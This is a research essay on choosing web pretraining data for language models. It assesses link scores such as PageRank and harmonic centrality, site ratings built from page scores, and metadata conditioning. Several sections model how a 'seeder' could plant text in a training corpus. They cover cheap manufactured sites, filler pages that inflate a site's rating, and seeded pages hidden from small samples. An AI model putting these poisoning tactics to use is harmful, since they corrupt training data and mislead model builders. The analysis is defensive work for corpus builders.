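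Common Crawl prefers harmonic centrality to PageRank because of spam. It says PageRank is easy to inflate with link farms, which are groups of sites that exist to link to a target, and that harmonic centrality is harder to "game". A simple calculation supports this for a crude farm. If a thousand crawled hosts link only to one target and no hosts link to them, they raise the target's PageRank to 851 times that of a host with no incoming links, but add only 1,000 to its harmonic centrality. A host that the whole well-connected core can reach within ten links gets at least 3.86 million from the core alone, so the farm's contribution would be negligible by comparison.

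The argument is much weaker for a single link from a well-placed site. Every host that can reach the linking site can then reach the target in at most one more step. Increasing a distance from *d* to *d* + 1 reduces 1/*d* by at most half, so the target gets at least half of the linking site's harmonic centrality, no matter how many other sites that site links to.

### How stable the ranks are

Ostendorff compared host ranks in a graph from the winter of 2023–24 with those in three later releases, the last about 15 months afterwards. Across the two scores, the rank correlations were between 0.851 and 0.923, where 1 would mean an identical order. Ostendorff concludes that host rankings barely change over a year.

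A single host's rank can still move considerably between releases. In a long ranking without ties, the rank correlation equals 1 minus six times the average squared change in rank, with ranks scaled from 0 to 1. A correlation of 0.851 corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) change of 16 percentile points, and 0.923 corresponds to 11. That is stable enough for Ostendorff's study, which used one graph for several crawls to examine the general relation between scores and pages. It is less reassuring for a builder who uses a fixed threshold, because many hosts near the threshold would pass or fail depending on which release the builder downloaded.

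The last release in the comparison covers May to July 2025, so these figures do not reflect the large changes in the number of edges since then. Some of the stability may also come from how Common Crawl chooses what to crawl. It crawls high-scoring hosts more deeply and so finds more of their outgoing links. The linked hosts then score higher in the next graph and are more likely to be crawled themselves. A host's outgoing links can't raise other hosts' scores until the crawler visits it.

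## Whether link scores select better training text

Since 2024, researchers have tested whether training only on pages from the best-linked hosts produces a better model. So far it has produced slightly worse models than training on a random sample. In 2026 one group beat random sampling by mixing pages from the most and least central hosts, but the evidence for that gain is weak, and the mixture would also help a seeder.

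### Training on the best-linked pages

Li and colleagues took web pages that had passed basic filters, looked up each host's PageRank in Common Crawl's graph, and left out hosts that had none. They sorted the remaining pages into five equal groups by PageRank, then trained one model on each group and another on a random sample from all five. Each model had 1.4 billion parameters and trained on 28.8 billion tokens. The scores below are on the 22-task average, where 0 means random guessing.

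| Training pages | Score |
|---|---|
| Sample from all five groups | 27.8 |
| Group 1 | 26.1 |
| Group 2 | 27.3 |
| Group 3 | 26.6 |
| Group 4 | 26.3 |
| Group 5 | 27.1 |

Group 1 probably has the highest PageRank, because it scored 26.1, the same as the top fifth in a separate test. The scores show no trend across the groups, and the lowest fifth scored a point higher than the highest.

Li and colleagues say they could not sufficiently explore how much scores vary when the same training is repeated. Training on their unfiltered pages gave a score of 27.8 here and 27.5 in another comparison, so a gap of a few tenths means little. All five groups did worse than the sample from the whole range, by 1.1 points on average, which is a more interesting difference. Each group may contain less variety than that sample, but one lucky run for the sample would produce the same pattern.

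Filters based on page text did much better than PageRank at the same model size. Unfiltered pages scored 27.5, and choosing pages by PageRank lowered the score by 1.4 points. Pages chosen by asking a language model whether each one was useful scored 28.6, and those chosen by a simple text classifier scored 30.2.

### Choosing what to crawl

Links might still be useful earlier, when a crawler decides which pages to fetch. Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) tested this in *CRAW4LLM* by simulating crawlers on 900 million English pages from ClueWeb22, a research snapshot of the web. Each crawler started from 10,000 random URLs and fetched the 10,000 highest-ranked URLs in every round until it had collected 20 million pages. One crawler ranked URLs by in-degree, the number of links to the individual page, another ranked them at random, and a third used the text classifier from Li and colleagues.

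The researchers then trained a model with 411 million parameters on each collection. For an upper bound, they trained another on pages that the same classifier ranked in the top tenth of the whole snapshot.

| How the crawler chose pages | Score | Share of the upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| In-degree | 15.6 | 69.5% |
| Random | 17.5 | 78.1% |
| Text classifier | 21.3 | 95.3% |
| Upper bound | 22.4 | 100% |

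Choosing pages by in-degree did worse than choosing them at random. When both crawlers fetched twice as many pages and the classifier then kept the better half, the gap narrowed to 83.3% against 87.7%. In a sample of pages, the correlation between in-degree and classifier score was about −0.11, so heavily linked pages scored slightly lower, if anything. One plausible reason is that the most-linked pages include home pages, login forms and privacy notices, which contain little prose.

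Yu and colleagues trained each model only once, and they counted links to pages, while a source weight would use links to hosts. The classifier's advantage as a crawling method is also smaller when every download is counted. They estimated that their crawler needed 21% as many pages as the in-degree crawler for the same result, but it has to download a page before it can score it. With all downloads included, the figure was 48%.

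Ostendorff ran the test on whole hosts, using 3.01 million pages from 532,628 hosts in an early 2024 crawl. Ten classifiers scored the pages, six for general quality and four for topics such as science. A simulated crawler took hosts in a set order until it had collected 10% of the pages. When it took hosts in order of harmonic centrality, it collected 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as it did in random order, depending on the classifier. A crawler given each host's share of high-scoring pages in advance would have collected 4.0 to 8.0 times as many.

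PageRank orderings gave similar results. PageRank order collected 0.73 times as many good pages as random order according to the classifier from Li and colleagues, but 1.47 times as many according to FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which identifies educational text. Whether link order helps therefore depends on the definition of quality. Ordering by centrality also narrowed the collection to 223 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .uk), compared with 422 for random order.

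These simulations did not train any language models, so they can't show whether the extra pages would have improved one. They also don't show whether central hosts are useful for finding new sites, because the crawler only reordered pages that Common Crawl had already fetched.

### How Common Crawl spends its crawl

Ostendorff also checked the real crawl, which is guided by harmonic centrality. Across 5.65 million hosts, the share of a host's known URLs that the crawler had fetched correlated at −0.08 with the share of its fetched pages that passed the GneissWeb quality filter. The correlation was also slightly negative in each of the six crawls tested from 2021 to 2024, ranging from −0.057 to −0.151.

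The overall correlation is close to zero partly because the crawler had fetched nearly everything it knew about on most hosts, which leaves little variation to measure. The median share of good pages was about 20% on the least-crawled hosts and 4% on those crawled almost completely. Assuming that unfetched pages are as good as fetched ones from the same host, Ostendorff estimates that the crawl left out 58 million good pages. Hosts under .uk held 23% of these missing pages, and news publishers and scholarly repositories were prominent among the sites that could be identified by type.

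A corpus builder shouldn't treat how many of a site's pages Common Crawl has archived as a sign that the site's text is good. This isn't a fault in the crawler, since Common Crawl set out to sample the web broadly and for many purposes.

### Language as a confounder

Some of the correlations between links and quality reflect differences in language. Classifiers trained on English can give odd scores to text in other languages. Li and colleagues' classifier gives non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English hosts 0.0005, but this gap is little evidence of which pages are better. English hosts also tend to be more central. When an analysis pools all languages, central hosts therefore tend to get lower scores from this classifier, even if centrality and quality are unrelated within each language.

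Ostendorff separated the two groups. The table gives the correlation of harmonic centrality with three classifiers' scores.

| Classifier | All hosts | English hosts | Other hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | −0.083 | +0.064 | +0.017 |
| FineWeb-Edu | +0.122 | +0.237 | +0.023 |
| Nemotron quality | +0.167 | +0.127 | +0.012 |

In the first row, the correlation is negative overall but positive in both groups. Nvidia's Nemotron classifier has the opposite bias and scores English hosts higher, so its correlation is higher overall than in either group. Two multilingual classifiers gave correlations of 0.137 and 0.186 among non-English hosts, so the near-zero values in the last column may partly reflect classifiers that can't score those pages reliably.

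A builder who wants to use link scores should therefore compare hosts within a language, though this would probably not help much. Even at the strongest correlation in the table, 0.237, central hosts have a wide mixture of good and bad pages. Language also can't explain why in-degree did worse than random choice in the crawl simulated by Yu and colleagues, since all the pages there were in English.

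Ostendorff suggests that Li and colleagues' PageRank groups may have hidden a similar effect, because PageRank correlates with higher quality among hosts that share a top-level domain. Training a model on the hosts with the highest PageRank within each top-level domain would test this directly.

### Mixing central and peripheral hosts

In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) expected models to learn patterns that apply to many subjects from pages on central hosts, and specialized knowledge from pages on peripheral ones. Their method, WebGraphMix, therefore gives each page its host's centrality and fills part of the training set from the most central hosts and the rest from the least central. They tested betweenness and Katz centrality, with five proportions of central text from none to all.

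They trained 412-million-parameter models on 8.2 billion tokens and 1.4-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens. The scores are plain percentages of correct answers, averaged over 23 tasks. Guessing earns points on this scale, so these scores aren't comparable with those from Li and colleagues.

| Selection | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.5 | 39.8 |
| Most central hosts, by betweenness | 31.1 | 39.4 |
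| Least central hosts, by betweenness | 31.6 | 40.0 |
| Half of each, by betweenness | 31.5 | 41.4 |
| One quarter central, by Katz | 32.6 | 39.5 |
| Text classifier | 34.5 | 42.3 |

A stand-in for PageRank scored 39.6 on the larger model, which is consistent with the older finding that PageRank doesn't help. The half-and-half mixture gained 1.6 points over random, about two thirds of the text classifier's gain. Based on the run times in the paper, computing the link scores took less than 27 GPU-hours (the paper's stated total is under 9), compared with about 360 to train one of the larger models.

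The other runs make the gain less impressive. The researchers tried ten selections based on betweenness or Katz centrality at the larger size and chose the winner on the same benchmark they used to report its score. The ten averaged 40.3, only half a point above random. Picking the highest of several noisy scores overstates the winner's advantage. A fair test would retrain a model on the winning mixture or score it on tasks not used to choose it.

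The best mixture also differed between the two model sizes. For the larger model, it was the one with half its text central by betweenness, which scored a point below random for the smaller model. For the smaller model, it was the one with a quarter of its text central by Katz, which beat random by only 0.1 and fell below random for the larger model. Badoni and colleagues conclude that the benefit grows with model size because the best gain rose from 0.1 to 1.6, but those two gains come from different mixtures. Dataset rankings are usually more consistent across model sizes. When Li and colleagues compared ten data-selection methods, the scores of their smallest models had a correlation of 0.84 with those of models 17 times as large.

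The results on individual tasks add to the doubt. Three of the 23 tasks account for more than half of the winning mixture's gain over random pages: CommonsenseQA (everyday questions with five possible answers), logic puzzles from law school admission tests, and a task about closing brackets in the right order. The average gain on the other 20 tasks was 0.8 points. CommonsenseQA scores are particularly unstable, ranging from 20.1% to 34.2% across the ten selections, when guessing would give 20%. On Jeopardy, a trivia test, the mixture scored 13.0%, lower than the 15.3% for random pages.

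The experiment is still a reason to be careful about discarding peripheral hosts. For both measures and both model sizes, the least central pages did better than the most central ones, by 0.5 to 1.3 points. This consistency across four comparisons is more persuasive than the score of any single mixture.

### Adding a text classifier

Combining betweenness with the text classifier gave the larger model its highest score, 43.8, which is 1.5 points above the classifier alone. Badoni and colleagues take this as evidence that links contain information the text doesn't, but the formula they print makes that unlikely for most hosts.

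Before combining the two scores, they convert each one to

exp(*s* − *s*max),

where *s* is the score and *s*max is the highest score of that kind. Facebook has the highest betweenness, 0.198, so its converted score is 1. English Wikipedia has 0.0246, which becomes 0.841. A host with no betweenness at all gets exp(−0.198), or 0.820. Most hosts have a betweenness below 0.00001, so they all have practically the same converted score, whether they are moderately linked or nearly isolated.

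Multiplying two exponentials adds their exponents, so ranking pages by the product is the same as ranking them by text score plus betweenness. Text scores run from 0 to 1. For a page on an ordinary host, betweenness can change the order only if another page's text score is almost identical, but it adds 0.198 to the score of a Facebook page.

For the peripheral half, the method divides centrality by the text score and keeps the pages with the lowest ratios. This again selects the pages with the highest text scores, apart from a penalty for the few largest platforms. If the runs used the printed formula, both halves of the winning mixture came from nearly the same list of pages.

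The results fit this explanation. Katz scores vary even less between most hosts, so choosing central or peripheral hosts should make almost no difference once the classifier is also used. Badoni and colleagues report nine combinations of Katz centrality with the classifier, ranging from entirely central to entirely peripheral hosts, and all nine scored between 43.0 and 43.2.

These runs and the paper's other combinations, 18 in all, beat the classifier alone, averaging 43.2 against 42.3. But the paper compares them all with a single score for the classifier. The classifier-only model did unusually badly on two tasks, with close to chance scores of 21.9% on CommonsenseQA and 50.8% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Those two tasks account for about 70% of the average gain, and on the other 21 the combinations were only about 0.3 points ahead. An unlucky baseline would explain much of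 the difference.

The researchers' group, PrincetonPLI, has published the centrality scores in the dataset *cc-centrality-scores*. In an earlier version of the paper, Badoni and colleagues promised to release the selection scripts once the paper was accepted. Those scripts would show which formula the runs used, and until someone checks them, the combined gain shouldn't count as evidence for link scores.

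### A graph of 13.9 million hosts

Badoni and colleagues describe their graph as the full Common Crawl host graph for late 2023 and early 2024, but report only 13.9 million nodes. Common Crawl's host graphs from 2025 and 2026 had between 240 million and 691 million nodes. Even the dataset in Common Crawl's *Web Graph Embeddings* (2026), which describes each host by its links, covers 52.9 million hosts.

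The paper doesn't explain the difference. The researchers may have kept only hosts with pages in their corpus, or removed hosts that appeared in Common Crawl only as link targets. They discarded about 5% of their documents because the hosts were missing from the graph, but that alone doesn't prove they had cut the graph down. The documents came from crawls before 2023, and some of the sites could have disappeared before the graph was built.

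Removing hosts would particularly affect betweenness, because it depends on which shortest paths exist. A host that connects two parts of the web in the full graph could appear peripheral in a smaller one. Betweenness computed on Common Crawl's complete graph might therefore select different pages.

The ten hosts with the highest betweenness include toptohigh.com, articlement.com and kingranks.com. Toptohigh.com, whose sample page is about business marketing, ranks above LinkedIn and English Wikipedia. Articlement.com has an article promoting a shuttle service to a ski resort. A host can raise its betweenness partly through its own outgoing links, which create paths through it to hosts that are otherwise hard to reach, so a high rank is poor evidence that other people value the site.

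### Larger training runs

All the language models in these experiments were small, so their builders could be selective. Badoni and colleagues chose 28 billion tokens from a pool of about 200 billion. A builder with far more compute would use up the best pages and then have to repeat them or accept pages with lower scores. A strict filter would then be harder to justify, because the discarded text could have provided something new.

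*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) is about whether filtering still helps when compute is plentiful. The experiments with link scores don't settle this for large runs, because a benefit at 28 billion tokens could shrink at 14 trillion, and so could the small loss from using only central hosts.

### The seeder at the edge of the graph

The mixture that scored best takes half its text from the periphery of the crawl graph, where a new manufactured site usually sits. Such a site has zero betweenness until at least one host links to it and it links to another. A corpus builder worried about seeders might therefore favour central hosts over that mixture.

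Suppose 0.1% of a 200-billion-token pool, or 200 million tokens, is seeded text, all of it on new hosts with zero betweenness. The builder selects 28 billion tokens for training, as in the experiment. The effect of the mixture depends on how the builder fills the peripheral half.

| Selection | Seeded tokens chosen | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 28 million | 0.10% |
| Central hosts only | 0 | 0% |
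| Half central, half random pages from the least central quarter of the text | 56 million | 0.20% |
| Half central, half filled from the lowest score upwards | 200 million | 0.71% |

The mixture doubles the seeder's share in one version and multiplies it by seven in the other. The seeder gets this benefit without doing anything. Anyone can make a site that looks obscure, because a site needs links from other sites only to look central.

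Using only central hosts would keep these sites out but make the model somewhat worse. Badoni and colleagues' larger model scored 0.4 points lower with betweenness and 0.6 lower with Katz centrality than with random pages. In Li and colleagues' experiments, using the top fifth by PageRank lowered the score by 1.7 points on their own scale. The losses in both studies are smaller than the gains from a text classifier in the same experiments, so a builder could perhaps restrict the corpus to central hosts, apply a classifier and still do better than random selection. None of the four experiments clearly tests that combination. The nearest run scored 42.8, but it used the formula that gives most hosts the same centrality.

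The restriction would also change whose writing the model learns from. Badoni and colleagues warn that central hosts tend to be large platforms dominated by English, and that selecting by centrality could leave out languages and regions with fewer links. As with an allowlist, someone seeding text could switch to admitted sites where anyone can post, which here include Facebook, YouTube and LinkedIn.

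The ten least central hosts in their graph include a Stockholm dance film company's site, a site of personal poems, and the Walkerton Kinsmen's site, which had their raffle rules. A site that a seeder set up last month could have the same link score as any of these.

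## Rating a site from the scores of its pages

A corpus builder with a text classifier can rate sites without using links. The classifier scores some of a site's pages, and the site's rating is a summary of those scores, such as their mean, their median or the share above a threshold. The builder can then use the rating to decide how many more pages to fetch from the site, or as a source weight for its unscored pages.

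The mean, the median and the share of good pages can rank sites differently. Suppose the five pages of blog.example.com score 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, while all five pages of the flour mill's site score 0.45. The mill has the higher mean (0.45 against 0.42) and the higher median (0.45 against 0.1). But if a page must score at least 0.5 to count as good, 40% of the blog's pages are good and none of the mill's are. A builder who plans to filter the pages afterwards should prefer the blog, because it has two pages worth keeping.

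*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a language model for mathematics, rated each domain by the share of its pages that a classifier had picked out as mathematical. The classifier first collected mathematical pages from 40 billion Common Crawl pages. If it had collected more than 10% of a domain's pages, the builders counted the whole domain as mathematical. They then used these domains to find pages the classifier had missed, and added them to its examples of good text for the next round.

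### How alike the pages of a site are

A site rating is only useful if pages from the same site tend to score alike. Ostendorff measured this with the between-host share of variance,

*r* = σ²between / (σ²between + σ²within),

where the first variance is between the average scores of hosts and the second is between pages of the same host. Across ten classifiers, *r* ranged from 0.43 to 0.62. The hosts were those of the link-order simulation, each with at least three pages in the sample.

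Even when a page's host explains half the variance in scores, the score of a single page remains quite uncertain. In a smaller sample, the FineWeb-Edu classifier's scores had a variance of 0.0131 between hosts and 0.0109 within them, so the between-host share of the variance, *r*, was 0.545. Guessing the overall average for every page would typically be off by 0.155. Guessing the average of the page's host instead would reduce the error by about a third, to 0.104.

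A host's pages can score alike for reasons other than quality. They usually share a language, and the classifier from Li and colleagues has a language bias, which probably raises its *r*. The classifier's page scores had a correlation of −0.459 with those of Nvidia's Nemotron quality classifier, so a site that rates well with one may rate badly with the other.

The similarity may not extend to other hosts under the same registered domain. *Data Scout* (Garg, Zahid et al., 2026) tested this with a live crawl for mathematical text that started from 82 hosts and could move to other hosts under the same registered domains. On the starting hosts, 28.5% of pages passed a classifier for good mathematical text, compared with 1.33% on the other hosts. The gap is partly due to the researchers having found the starting hosts by searching for mathematics, but it is still a good reason not to give shop.example.com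 the blog's rating.

### How far to trust a few pages

Three excellent pages could come from an excellent site or be a lucky draw from an average one. The standard correction moves the sample mean towards the mean of all sites:

rating = *w* × (sample mean) + (1 − *w*) × (overall mean), where *w* = *nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Here *n* is the number of sampled pages. If the total variance is 1, hosts' true averages have variance *r*, and the mean of *n* random pages differs from its host's true average with variance (1 − *r*)/*n*. The weight *w* is *r* divided by the sum of these two variances. The table shows the result for *r* = 0.5, a sample mean of 0.8 and an overall mean of 0.2.

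| Pages sampled | Weight on the sample | Site's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

Over the range of *r* that Ostendorff found, the weight for three pages is between 0.69 and 0.83. Ostendorff uses the same expression to show the effect of noise in the host scores. With about five pages per host, a perfect signal would still have a correlation of about 0.9 with those scores, so small samples can't explain why harmonic centrality's correlations were so close to zero.

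Ostendorff also tested directly how well a few pages predict the rest of a host. A page counted as good if it scored above 0.5. The test compared the share of good pages in the sample with the share among the host's other pages. The rank correlation was 0.53 with three sampled pages and 0.57 with five, and it levelled off at around 15 to 20 pages.

These correlations are lower than expected for an *r* of 0.5, which by the formula would give about 0.8 for a three-page sample on hosts with ten pages. This is probably because the test reduced each score to good or bad, which discards information and leaves only four possible shares of good pages in a three-page sample. A correlation of 0.53 fits an *r* of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 for good-or-bad labels, and the weight on three pages would then be between 0.25 and 0.43. A builder who rates sites by the share of good pages should therefore measure *r*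 for those labels instead of using the value for raw scores.

The formula also assumes that the sampled pages are chosen at random, but a live crawler reaches some pages much sooner than others. In the crawl by Garg and colleagues, 39% of the first 500 pages from a host were good, but this fell to about 15% after 20,000 pages. Only large sites have that many pages, which may explain part of the fall. Even so, a rating based on the first pages fetched could be far too high for the rest of the site.

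### Sampling first, then crawling deeper

Ostendorff simulated a crawler that fetches three pages from every host, ranks the hosts by their share of good pages, and then fetches everything from the best ones until its budget runs out. With a small budget, it collected up to 7.8 times as many good pages as a crawler that went equally deep on every host. The advantage fell to 1.7 times as the budget grew, because choosing hosts matters less when a crawler can fetch most of the pages. The simulated crawler came close to matching one given every host's true share in advance. Going deeper on hosts with high harmonic centrality barely helped.

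Like the link-order simulation, this one only replayed pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, and it trained no language models. It left out hosts with very few pages, so three pages may not be enough to rate an arbitrary site. The policy could also leave out languages and kinds of writing that the classifier scores poorly.

Garg and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence with a crawler that surveyed 10,000 hosts found through searches for mathematical topics. It reached its limit of 500 pages on 4,824 of them, and went on to crawl the 1,146 where at least 10% of the surveyed pages were good. Of all the pages it scored, 21.9% were good, compared with 0.31% in a random sample of an existing web corpus. Using a search engine to find the hosts accounts for some of that difference.

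The researchers then continued training a 3-billion-parameter model on 1.9 billion tokens from the crawl. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 25.6% to 28.7%. Training on the same amount of text from FineMath, whose builders filtered Common Crawl page by page, gave 28.8%. This suggests that rating hosts first can lead a crawler to useful text. In a sample of the crawled pages, 63.2% were missing from Common Crawl. The researchers did not compare their method with a crawler that scores every page as it goes, so the experiment doesn't show that rating whole hosts works better.

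### Rating a domain by how well models predict it

A quality classifier depends on somebody's examples of good text. Thrush, Potts and Hashimoto (2024), in *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations*, rated domains without any. They took 90 public language models and measured each one's loss, meaning how badly it predicts a text, on 25 pages from each of 9,841 domains. If the models with a low loss on a domain also tend to do well on a benchmark, the domain gets a high rating. For domain *j*, the rating is

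γ*j* = Σ sign(*yk* − *yl*) × (rank*j*(*xk,j*) − rank*j*(*xl,j*)).

The sum covers all pairs of models *k* and *l*, where *y* is a model's error rate on the benchmark and *x* is its loss on the domain. Each pair raises the rating if the model with more errors also has the higher loss. The method then takes all the text from the highest-rated domain, then the next, until the training budget is full. In their main experiments, the researchers also trained a text classifier to tell chosen domains from rejected ones and used it to select individual pages.

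With 160-million-parameter models and eight benchmarks, this version had an average rank of 1.75 among seven methods, compared with 3.75 for no selection. The classifier from Li and colleagues ranked slightly better, at 1.375, but only when someone matched the language to each test by hand. Thrush and colleagues then announced larger experiments in advance, committing themselves to publishing failures too. With models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, their method helped when selecting from raw web text, but not from text that had already been extensively filtered. Nearly all domains in the filtered text had correlations between 0.29 and 0.33, so the correlations barely distinguished them.

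The highest-rated domains for a test of school science questions are an odd mix that includes an animal hospital, an optometry practice and two children's hospitals. A high rating means that better models predict a domain's pages better, which doesn't necessarily make those pages a good source of science.

*Predictive Data Selection* (Shum, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares selecting data by domain with selecting it by page, using 1-billion-parameter models trained on 30 billion tokens chosen from the same 300-billion-token pool.

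| Selection | Average score |
|---|---|
| Random | 28.1 |
| Whole domains, by perplexity correlation | 28.6 |
| Pages, by a classifier trained on those domain ratings | 29.3 |
| Pages, by the classifier from Li and colleagues | 31.2 |
| Pages, by a classifier trained on page ratings | 33.4 |

When the method selected whole domains, about 1,500 of them filled the budget. The Guardian's share of the text rose from 0.12% to 1.12%, while Wikipedia, which had only a middling correlation, could be left out entirely. Training a classifier on the domain ratings avoided some of this loss, but its positive examples included bad pages from good domains and excluded good pages from rejected ones. Words such as "Archives" and "Navigation" strongly raised a page's score.

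The last row is the researchers' own method, which differs from the domain method both in its unit of selection and in using six models from one family to rate pages instead of 90 assorted ones. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of rating whole domains, but both methods based on domain ratings did worse than both based on pages alone.

### Letting the model learn from the address

A builder can also leave the rating to the language model by labeling each page with its source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the host name in front of every page for the first 90% of training and removed it for the last 10%, so that the finished model would work without it. They did not train the model to predict the host name. After 160 billion tokens, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 56.7 on ten tasks,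 compared with 55.7 for standard training, which needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7.

The gain was the same when Gao and colleagues replaced each host name with a random string. The model could no longer recognize "wikipedia" as a word, but it could still learn which pages came from the same host. Short topic labels worked almost as well, at 56.6. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to favour useful sources or may organize what it learns by source, but their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

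Later experiments make the gain look less dependable. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found no gain from Gao and colleagues' recipe in their own setup. When they instead showed the full URL in 90% of cases throughout training, the model needed only 60 billion tokens to match 100 billion tokens of standard training, but only when each test question came with five worked examples. Without examples, the final scores were 46.9 and 46.7. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) offers an explanation. In its tests on artificial languages, models trained with metadata labels became worse at identifying the kind of text from a short prompt.

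Putting a page's quality score in front of its text can speed up pretraining about as much as putting its URL there. In *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens with detailed scores again matched one trained on 100 billion tokens the standard way. Scores rounded to three levels didn't help. Using both the URL and the detailed score sped up early training, but the final model was no better than one trained with neither.

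Labelling sources could help someone who plants false pages on a reputable domain. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies mixed with seven times as much junk. The junk cut the amount of biographical knowledge a model could store by a factor of 20, but only by a factor of 2 when a special token marked the biographies, even though nobody told the model that the token meant useful text. If a model likewise learns to store more from reputable domains, it may also store more from false pages on them. None of these experiments planted such pages, so the size of that risk is unknown.

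### Earning a rating and spending it

A seeder can exploit a site rating made from page scores by publishing sound pages to raise the rating, so that seeded pages on the same site benefit from it. Unlike a link score, this rating depends only on what the site's owner writes.

Suppose a manufactured site has 200 sound pages about baking and 10 seeded pages. The classifier scores 190 of the sound pages at 0.8 and wrongly scores the other ten, mostly tables of ingredients, at 0.4. The seeded pages are either crude, scoring 0.2, or polished, scoring 0.8. A corpus builder can apply a threshold of 0.5 in several ways.

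| What must reach 0.5 | Crude seeded pages admitted | Polished seeded pages admitted | Sound pages dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's mean | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The site's lowest score | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| The page's own score | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The average of the page's score and the site's mean | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The site's mean is about 0.75 with crude seeded pages and 0.78 with polished ones, so every page passes the first rule. The seeder could add up to 186 crude pages, nearly one for every sound page, before the mean fell below 0.5. If the rule instead admitted every page of a site with more than 10% good pages, the seeder could add almost 1,700.

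The minimum rule excludes the polished pages only because of the ten misjudged tables. A seeder can find those tables with a public classifier and delete them, and all the remaining pages then get in. Honest site owners don't usually check their pages this way. If 5% of sound pages score too low, independently of one another, only about one honest 200-page site in 28,500 would have no low-scoring page. The minimum rule would therefore favour the manufactured site over nearly every honest site of its size.

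Averaging the page's score with the site's mean seems to do best in the table, since it keeps the misjudged tables and still excludes the crude pages. But a page on this site then needs a score of only 0.25 to be included, while a page on a site with a mean of 0.2 needs 0.8. The seeder can therefore get much worse text included from this site than from an ordinary one.

Rating the site from a small sample makes the seeded pages easier to hide. A random sample of three pages would miss all ten seeded pages 86% of the time, and a sample of five would miss them 78% of the time. The seeder can improve these odds by putting the pages deep in the site or by adding them after the builder has rated it. The correction for small samples doesn't help, because it guards against chance errors in sampling. With all 200 sound pages scored and *r* = 0.5, it gives the site's own mean a weight of 0.995.

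Generating 200 sound pages of 1,000 tokens each would cost $2, assuming a price of $10 per million generated tokens. The pages would have to be original enough to pass deduplication and good enough to score well on the classifier, but they wouldn't need readers or inbound links.

Scoring each page separately stops a site's sound pages from helping its crude ones, and it also selected better training text in experiments by Shum and colleagues. It doesn't catch polished pages that make false claims, since a false claim can be as well written as a true one. A builder can still use site ratings to decide where to crawl if each page must then pass on its own score. The manufactured site's good rating would get more of its pages fetched, but it wouldn't get a crude page into the corpus. If the site's rating also counts towards admission, a seeder may not need to write the 200 sound pages, because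 on a platform with many authors other people have already written them.

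## Sites where many people publish

A site rating makes sense when one owner is responsible for everything on the site, which isn't the case for blog hosts, forums, code hosts and social networks. Blogspot carries hundreds of thousands of blogs by unrelated people. On GitHub, a large company's documentation has the same domain as a project somebody uploaded yesterday. A single forum page can contain posts by twenty people. A score for the whole domain describes the platform's average author, or perhaps only how well known the platform is, and a seeder who opens an account gets the same score as everyone else.

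Many of the best-linked hosts are platforms where many people publish. Common Crawl's *IPv6 Adoption Across the Top 100,000 Web Hosts* (2026) ranks hosts by harmonic centrality in the graph for December 2025 to February 2026. Facebook is first, and YouTube, Instagram, Twitter and LinkedIn are fifth to eighth. The rest of the top ten is Google's home page, three hosts that serve fonts or tracking code, and gmpg.org, whose address appears in the code of many blog templates. GitHub is 19th and Reddit 58th. Under the host scores that Badoni and colleagues used, any Facebook post ranks above every Wikipedia article.

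### Choosing the unit

Suppose the rye-bread blogger moves to ryebread.blogspot.com and publishes a small program for converting recipes at github.com/ryebread. A corpus builder could assign a reputation to any of five units.

| Unit | Example | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered domain | blogspot.com | Links to any blog on it, millions of pages, entries on lists | Treats all authors alike |
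| Host | ryebread.blogspot.com | Links to this blog, its own pages | Free to create |
| Path | github.com/ryebread | Pages whose addresses begin this way | Has no node in the crawl graph |
| Account | The user "ryebread" | Joining date, earlier posts, votes, removals | A crawl records little of this |
| Page | One recipe | Its text and any links to it | Shows nothing about the author's other work |

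Scoring smaller units separates authors better but leaves less evidence about each one. A new blog may have three pages and no links from other sites. If the builder uses the platform's average to make up for the missing evidence, the blog again starts with a reputation that other authors earned. Even with the usual correction for small samples, a blog with three scored pages could get a quarter of its rating from that average. The average for the platform's new accounts would be a safer starting point, but the builder would have to know which accounts are new.

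### Why all of Blogspot counts as one site

The public suffix list, which Common Crawl uses to find registered domains, has two sections. The ICANN section, named after the body that coordinates domain names, contains endings such as .com and co.uk. The private section contains ordinary registered domains, such as blogspot.com, whose owners let other people use their subdomains. Mozilla, whose volunteers help maintain the list, says the private section is for owners whose subdomain users have no reason to trust one another. Browsers need the list for security because without it, according to the Public Suffix List website, a site under co.uk could set a cookie that the browser would send to every other site under co.uk. Most software that uses the list applies both sections.

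Common Crawl applies only the ICANN section of the Public Suffix List. *Host- and Domain-Level Web Graphs Aug/Sept/Oct 2017* (Nagel, 2017) gives the example of foo.blogspot.com, which becomes part of blogspot.com in the domain graph. Common Crawl repeated the rule in a discussion that Baranawal started in 2021. Its page index groups blogs the same way, so blog hosts top the list of domains that Hugging Face drew from the April 2026 crawl.

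The 2017 release also gives a good reason to score large units. Common Crawl had identified 300,000 spam domains with 2.25 billion hosts, an average of 7,500 per domain. They accounted for about 44% of all hosts in the graph but less than 2% of the crawled pages. Merging hosts by registered domain reduces each spam domain to a single node.

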